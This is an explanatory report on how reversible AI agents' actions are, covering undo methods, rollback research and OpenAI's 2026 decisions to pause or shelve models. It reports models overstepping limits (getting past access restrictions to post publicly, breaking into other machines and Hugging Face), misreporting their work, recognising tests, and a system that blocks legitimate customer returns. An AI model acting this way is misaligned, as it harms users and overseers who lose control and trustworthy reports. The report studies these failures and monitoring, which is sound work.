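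The labels are provisional. AI helped draft them, and Sufi was the only reviewer. He examined a sample of 150 tools, and for most of them he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Of the 148 tools he rated, only 75 kept their draft label, while 67 moved to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one.

The sample included all 31 tools that the AI's draft had labelled restorable (R1), the class in which an agent may change things without asking. Sufi, who reviewed the labels, gave that one to only two tools. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. The AI also proposed "no effect" for a browser search tool that can save its results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi don't use the match rate to measure accuracy, since the reviewer could also be wrong.

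Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce approval prompts in a test by Waghmare and Sufi. They used recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs to count how often different rules would have made the agent ask for approval. Asking before every change would have produced 1,895 prompts. Their own rule, which combines reversibility classes with a check for leaked data, would have produced 1,904. Saving copies of files beforehand, so that some edits could be undone, removed only one of those prompts. The recordings came from simulated tasks, and an agent that mostly edits private files might benefit more.

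### When someone else has edited the file

By the time Railway recovered PocketOS's database, the rental firms had been working from the three-month-old copy for about two days. The recovered database ended on Friday afternoon, so it can't have contained any bookings they had made or rebuilt since. Replacing the old copy with the recovered one would have erased that work, unless someone combined the two.

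Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with a single text file. Suppose the file is the shop's delivery page:

1. The software saves a copy of the page at 10:00.
2. The agent then changes the delivery time in the first paragraph from three days to five, which is wrong.
3. At 10:30 a colleague corrects the phone number in the third paragraph.
4. At 11:00 the shop owner notices the wrong delivery time and asks for an undo.

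If the software restores the 10:00 copy, the file returns exactly to its earlier state. This corrects the delivery time but also undoes the colleague's change to the phone number.

A more cautious method restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. Here it would do nothing, which keeps the phone number but also leaves the wrong delivery time in the file.

The third method, a three-way merge, compares the page before the agent's edit, just after it, and as it is now. The difference between the first two versions is the agent's change, and the difference between the last two is the colleague's, so the software can remove the agent's change and keep the colleague's.

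Waghmare and Sufi ran each method on four versions of a sample file and got the same result every time:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if untouched | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mistake undone | Mistake undone | Mistake undone |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Mistake undone, colleague's work lost | No change made | Mistake undone, colleague's work kept |
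| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | No change made | No change made |

If the software couldn't save a copy to begin with, it treated the edit as irreversible and held it back.

A merge is the best of the three, but someone still has to read the page afterward, because the merge only checks whether the edits overlap, not whether the result makes sense. If the agent had raised the price of a candle from $12 to $15 and the colleague had then written "two candles cost $30" further down, the merge would restore the $12 price and keep the $30 total.

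### Undo commands that remove the wrong thing

Waghmare and Sufi found cases where the built-in undo commands in Git and databases restored too little or removed the wrong work.

In Git, a programmer saves a set of changes as a commit. The draft labels marked an agent's commit as restorable because a standard command takes back the latest commit, and in simple cases this worked. But if a colleague committed after the agent did, the command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work wasn't lost, but someone would have had to notice that it was missing from the history.

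The same command also failed when the agent committed while Git was partway through merging two lines of work. It restored the files correctly but not Git's record that a merge was in progress, so a programmer who looked only at the files would think the undo had worked.

In a small database, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also erased the new row. The database now matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have counted this as a successful recovery. In another test, the tool had already made its update permanent by the time it finished, so the database's ROLLBACK command had nothing to undo.

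They also looked at an agent closing a browser tab that contains an unsaved message. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three browsers. Drafts reliably came back only where the page itself had saved every change. Closing a tab therefore has no single class, because the same command may be harmless on one website and destroy an hour's writing on another.

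Waghmare and Sufi designed these tests to check particular claims, and each test used only two or four short sample texts. The tests show that the failures can happen but don't measure how often. Both researchers work at the small company that proposed the classes, and no independent reviewer has checked the labels. The tests also didn't cover two people changing a file at the same moment, when a merge is most likely to go wrong.

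### Reversing a chain of actions

An agent's job may run through several companies' systems, and no single saved copy covers them all. *Sagas*, a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, proposed a way to handle this by dividing a long process into steps and pairing each one with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

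Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to arrange a stall at a Christmas fair. It pays for the pitch, hires a van and asks her assistant to work that day, but then can't get the insurance that the fair requires. Working backwards, it tells the assistant she isn't needed, cancels the van and asks for the pitch fee back. The van company keeps a $30 deposit, and the assistant has already turned down another shift. Compensation is only meant to leave the shop owner in an acceptable position, which may differ slightly from the one she started in, as it does here.

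Compensating actions can fail. If a job needs three of them and each works 95% of the time, independently, all three will work only about 86% of the time. Long jobs are therefore harder to reverse than short ones, even if every step has a good compensating action.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) describes two recent systems that apply this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, has a separate "undo agent" that keeps a list of completed actions to reverse.

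Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, looks for a way to undo an agent's action before the agent takes it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed and what is lost in doing so. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these notes for a sequence of reversing actions. It scores each action from 0 to 1 and gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. In their tests, an exact reversal could score 1, a compensation with a small loss scored about 0.86, and an effect on the outside world scored 0. POLAR blocked any change that scored below 0.80.

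The researchers tested POLAR on simulated customer service in three industries, using six AI models, mostly small. The table shows each model's average score, from 0 to 1, with and without POLAR.

| Industry | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | +0.05 | −0.06 |

The retail results show a problem with treating irreversible actions as unsafe. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods there, which are hard to reverse but may be exactly what the customer wants. A shop whose agent refused to process returns would avoid mistaken ones but would lose customers. Asking the customer to confirm would make more sense than refusing, but Kang and colleagues don't have reliable results for a version that asks.

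Even the gains for airlines may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues tested a version whose airline notes contained no usable reversals, so it blocked nearly every change. Its score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. The weaker models may have been making so many wrong changes that blocking nearly all changes helped. POLAR also never carries out the reversal it finds, so its approval shows only that a way to reverse the change has been documented.

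### Rewinding the agent together with its files

Researchers have studied what agents store much more than how they recover. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more complete attempts at rollback, built for long engineering tasks. Before each decision the model makes, the software saves a checkpoint of the files in the agent's working folder and the agent's context, meaning the conversation and tool results so far. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what it has learned. The software then restores the files and context and adds the note.

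In one task, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a program for reading astronomical images and make a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately broken, and it had to leave them as they were. Run with the wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote all six with valid images. An agent that could only continue from that point made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. One that had to start from scratch after each failure got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it still hadn't finished after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program. It kept its repairs, recovered the six files and chose the right setting the second time.

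Zhuang and colleagues also ran 82 tasks with the larger GPT-5.4, removing one part of the system at a time:

| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind with files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Rewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Rewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Rewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than having no rewind, presumably because the agent would resume work as if the later changes had never happened, while the files still contained them. Rewinding without the note was also worse than carrying on, perhaps because the agent repeated mistakes it could no longer remember.

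In another test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had already failed and had the agent try again from the same point. It completed 15 when it could rewind and 4 when it couldn't. On an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

The agent had a lot of help noticing its errors. Whenever it submitted work on the 82 tasks, an automatic checker described the first requirement it hadn't met. Few users of agents have such a checker, and without one an agent may never recognise that it should rewind. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on outside checks to detect when the agent is stuck.

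Rewinding to a checkpoint also restores only the files in the working folder. It could not have undone the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent that request over the network to Railway. Rewinding could even make some outside effects worse. If an agent emails a customer and then rewinds to a checkpoint before the email, its restored context no longer shows that it sent the email, so it may send it again unless the note mentions it. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what an agent can repeat after a restore.

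### How recovery fails

In the earlier break-even example, delegation was worthwhile only if people noticed and repaired about 90% of errors. Repairing an error by rollback requires that someone notices it in time, that the earlier state was saved, that the saved copy survives, that restoring it doesn't destroy later work, and that the effects haven't spread beyond what rollback can reverse. If these five conditions were independent and equally likely to hold, each would have to hold about 98% of the time to reach that 90%.

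**The error is noticed too late.** Railway keeps scheduled daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. Suppose a customer schedules all three, an agent corrupts some records on 1 June and someone notices on 11 June. All the remaining daily backups contain the error. The newest clean copy may be a weekly one from up to seven days before the error, so restoring it whole would lose between 10 and 17 days of work. If nobody notices for more than three months, no clean copy is left.

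**Nobody saved the earlier state.** Apart from its off-site disaster backups, Railway backs up a customer's data only if the customer turns backups on. In *Volume data loss*, another thread on Railway's forum, a customer found that the tables holding a live application's course and member data were empty. The customer had never set up backups, and Railway's support bot replied that it had no automatic snapshots to restore. The volume was intact, so a 48-hour delay on deleting volumes would not have helped. Checkpoints can have similar gaps. Replit's one-click rollback, for instance, leaves the database unchanged by default.

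**Deleting the original can also delete its backups.** In August, four months after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's documentation still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and advised customers to export a separate copy of the database to protect against losing the volume. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after accidentally replacing a database's volume and was told that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period but a wiped one apparently does not. An agent, or a person in a hurry, could easily treat the two commands as equivalent.

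**Restoring a backup removes later work from the live database.** When a customer restores a Railway backup, a volume made from it replaces the current one, and anything added since the backup is missing until someone copies it across. Railway doesn't apply the change immediately, so the customer has a chance to consider this first. For a busy application, combining the two versions could take far longer than the restore.

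**The effects have already reached other people or systems.** After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers no longer had accounts in the database, but Stripe, which handles its payments, had not been rolled back and was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out.

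## OpenAI's decisions to withdraw, restore and shelve models that exceeded instructions

When an agent exceeds its instructions, a user may be able to restore her files, but only the developer can withdraw the model. OpenAI did this with two models in 2026. It suspended its own staff's access to one and later restored access, and in September it shelved the other, which it had planned to release publicly in October.

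### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, a post from 20 July 2026, describes the first decision. It concerned a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods and that had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff were using the model with limits and monitoring when it began to do things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

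In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that improved the result. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions that should have blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour getting past them and then posted the result publicly.

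OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The disclosure probably did little harm, since it mostly helped people train a small model faster. But if the post had contained a customer's data, closing it would not have undone the disclosure either.

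In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and told the user it was doing so, but the message could only help if someone read it in time.

OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because steps that each looked acceptable could together produce a result nobody would have approved. It paused internal access to the model.

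### What changed before staff got the model back

OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. Finally, it made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

The memory training addresses a real weakness, but that weakness probably didn't cause the GitHub post. The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, which it could have done even with a perfect memory.

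In the break-even formula, the training should lower *p*, the chance of a harmful error, and the monitor should raise *q*, the chance that someone notices in time. None of the changes raises *r*, the chance that recovery works. For a public post, *r* is close to zero, so the monitor has to pause the session before the post goes out.

After a pause, the user decides whether the model may continue. The experiments on approval prompts suggest that this decision is a weak point, although people may pay more attention to occasional warnings than to constant ones. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less, which may help users stay attentive but could also let through more actions that should be stopped.

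### How far the evidence supports the restoration

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gave no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always misbehave in the same way in replays.

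Some of the misses were more serious than "low severity" suggests. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out and never ran. In another, without a good reason, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to get into those of other employees. These actions caused little damage partly because they failed, and the same choices could do much more harm elsewhere.

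OpenAI's other evidence is that it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught such behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. It is unclear whether any of the weaknesses affected the monitor for the long-running model.

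In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later deactivated the other but has not publicly named it, so outsiders can't tell whether it was the long-running model.

The published evidence is enough to justify a limited trial that OpenAI can stop, which is all OpenAI claimed, but it would not be enough to justify releasing the model to the public.

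### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, as a model that stayed within its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

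Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better at finishing demanding work without help but did worse on alignment tests, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal article. The model went ahead with work without asking the user's permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and telling users about its work.

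Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model to stay within its limits without becoming "lazy" when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. The long-running model posed the same difficulty. Its persistence helped it solve hard problems but also kept it working on the GitHub post after earlier models had stopped. People will have less reason to delegate to a model that gives up easily, even though it will overreach less.

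False reports are a separate problem because they affect whether anyone notices that an agent exceeded its instructions. In the earlier example of a $5,000 loss, delegating stops being worthwhile if misleading reports cut the share of errors the user notices from 95% to 85%, even if the agent makes no more errors than before and every attempted recovery succeeds.

Jain's reported statements include neither the model's scores nor the bar it had to meet, and a single score would not settle whether a model stays in scope. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations. But GPT-6 Astra had done far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test of scope. Whether a model stays in scope evidently depends a great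 deal on the situation, and a customer who trusted one version of Astra would have had little reason to trust the next.

### The version that OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes the system card, the safety report released with the model. The card reported that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work.

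OpenAI seems to have largely reversed the decline in staying within scope, but GPT-6.2 still reported on its work less honestly than September's model did, and dishonest reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than giving a false account of an action, and the problem may have been smaller than in GPT-6.1. Without comparable scores for all three models, outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI applied the standard differently.

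The system card also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes its alignment scores harder to interpret, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Withdrawing a model does not undo what it did

A deployment is reversible if the developer can stop people from using the model, but that does not make the model's actions reversible. OpenAI could suspend the long-running model, for example, but the contestants would still know its method.

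| How people get the model | Can OpenAI withdraw it? | What remains afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal access | Yes | Whatever the model has already sent, posted or changed | OpenAI's July post |
| Public access through OpenAI's servers | Yes, with disruption | The same effects, for many more people, and products built on the model | Inference |
| Published weights | No | Every downloaded copy | Altman's statement |

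A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. In 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed a model whose weights the company planned to publish. According to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, he explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

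As far as is known, OpenAI did not plan to publish the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could have closed access later. But if the shop owner had built her customer-service agent on the model and OpenAI then withdrew it, she would have to switch to another, retest her instructions and perhaps stop answering customers in the meantime. Any refunds the agent had wrongly promised would still stand. OpenAI might also hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depended on, so a public release is harder to reverse than the ability to close access suggests.

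None of Jain's reported statements gives the difficulty of withdrawal as a reason for shelving the model. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. The difficulty of withdrawal would be a good reason for a higher bar, but so would the number of people affected, the company's reputation and the risk of regulation. OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale.

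Shelving the model was easier to reverse than releasing it. OpenAI could have changed its mind a month later and released the same model, losing only time. Withdrawing the model after a month of use would not have undone what it did during that month.

However, a model restricted to internal use can still affect outsiders if it can reach the internet. The Straits Times reported that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

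### The case for gradual release

OpenAI concludes instead from its experience with the long-running model that developers should release models gradually and learn from what goes wrong. Its tests had missed the failures, but limited use exposed them before many people had access. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do.

For example, suppose a model causes a serious failure once in 10,000 tasks, and people notice every one. A trial of 30,000 tasks would have about a 95% chance of revealing the problem and would cause three failures on average. A full release that ran ten million tasks before anyone acted would cause about 1,000.

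But the trial can reveal the problem only if failures occur. Losing three afternoons of work would be acceptable, but leaking medical records three times might not be. If people notice only one failure in ten, the same 95% chance of detecting the problem requires 300,000 tasks and about 30 failures. Gradual release therefore works well for failures that people notice quickly and can repair, and badly for hidden or irreversible ones.

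It seems slightly too strong to say, as some versions of the objection do, that gradual release works only if its effects can be repaired. The GitHub post was irreversible, but finding the weakness that way was probably worth the small harm. The losses from a trial have to be bearable, and the most dependable way to ensure that is to be able to repair them.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the early access was meant to let businesses fix security vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to phase a release, but a trial lasting a few days with a small group will mostly reveal common failures.

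The case for gradual release is also weak for GPT-6.1 Astra. Limited use is valuable because it reveals failures that tests miss, but tests had already found this problem. Customers would have borne the risk of a known problem, although their experience might have shown how often it mattered in real work.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts part of the objection. It says some failures are "too consequential to risk appearing in deployment", and for these OpenAI has other AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. These audits have caught models inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI also removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue them. Another model simulates the responses of the new model's tools, so deletions don't affect real data.

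The drawback is that a model may notice the simulation. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore overstated how often these models would ignore warnings, but they could understate other kinds of failure. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even when the measured failure rates were inaccurate.

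Restricting what a model can reach is another way to limit the harm from trials. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model, which Mint reports was not GPT-6.1 Astra, gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with internet access cut off and after agents had tested its defences for weaknesses. Future mistakes in training should therefore be easier to contain. But OpenAI can't observe how a model would behave on the internet if it trains without access, and the company acknowledges that safeguards which block actions also limit what the company can learn.
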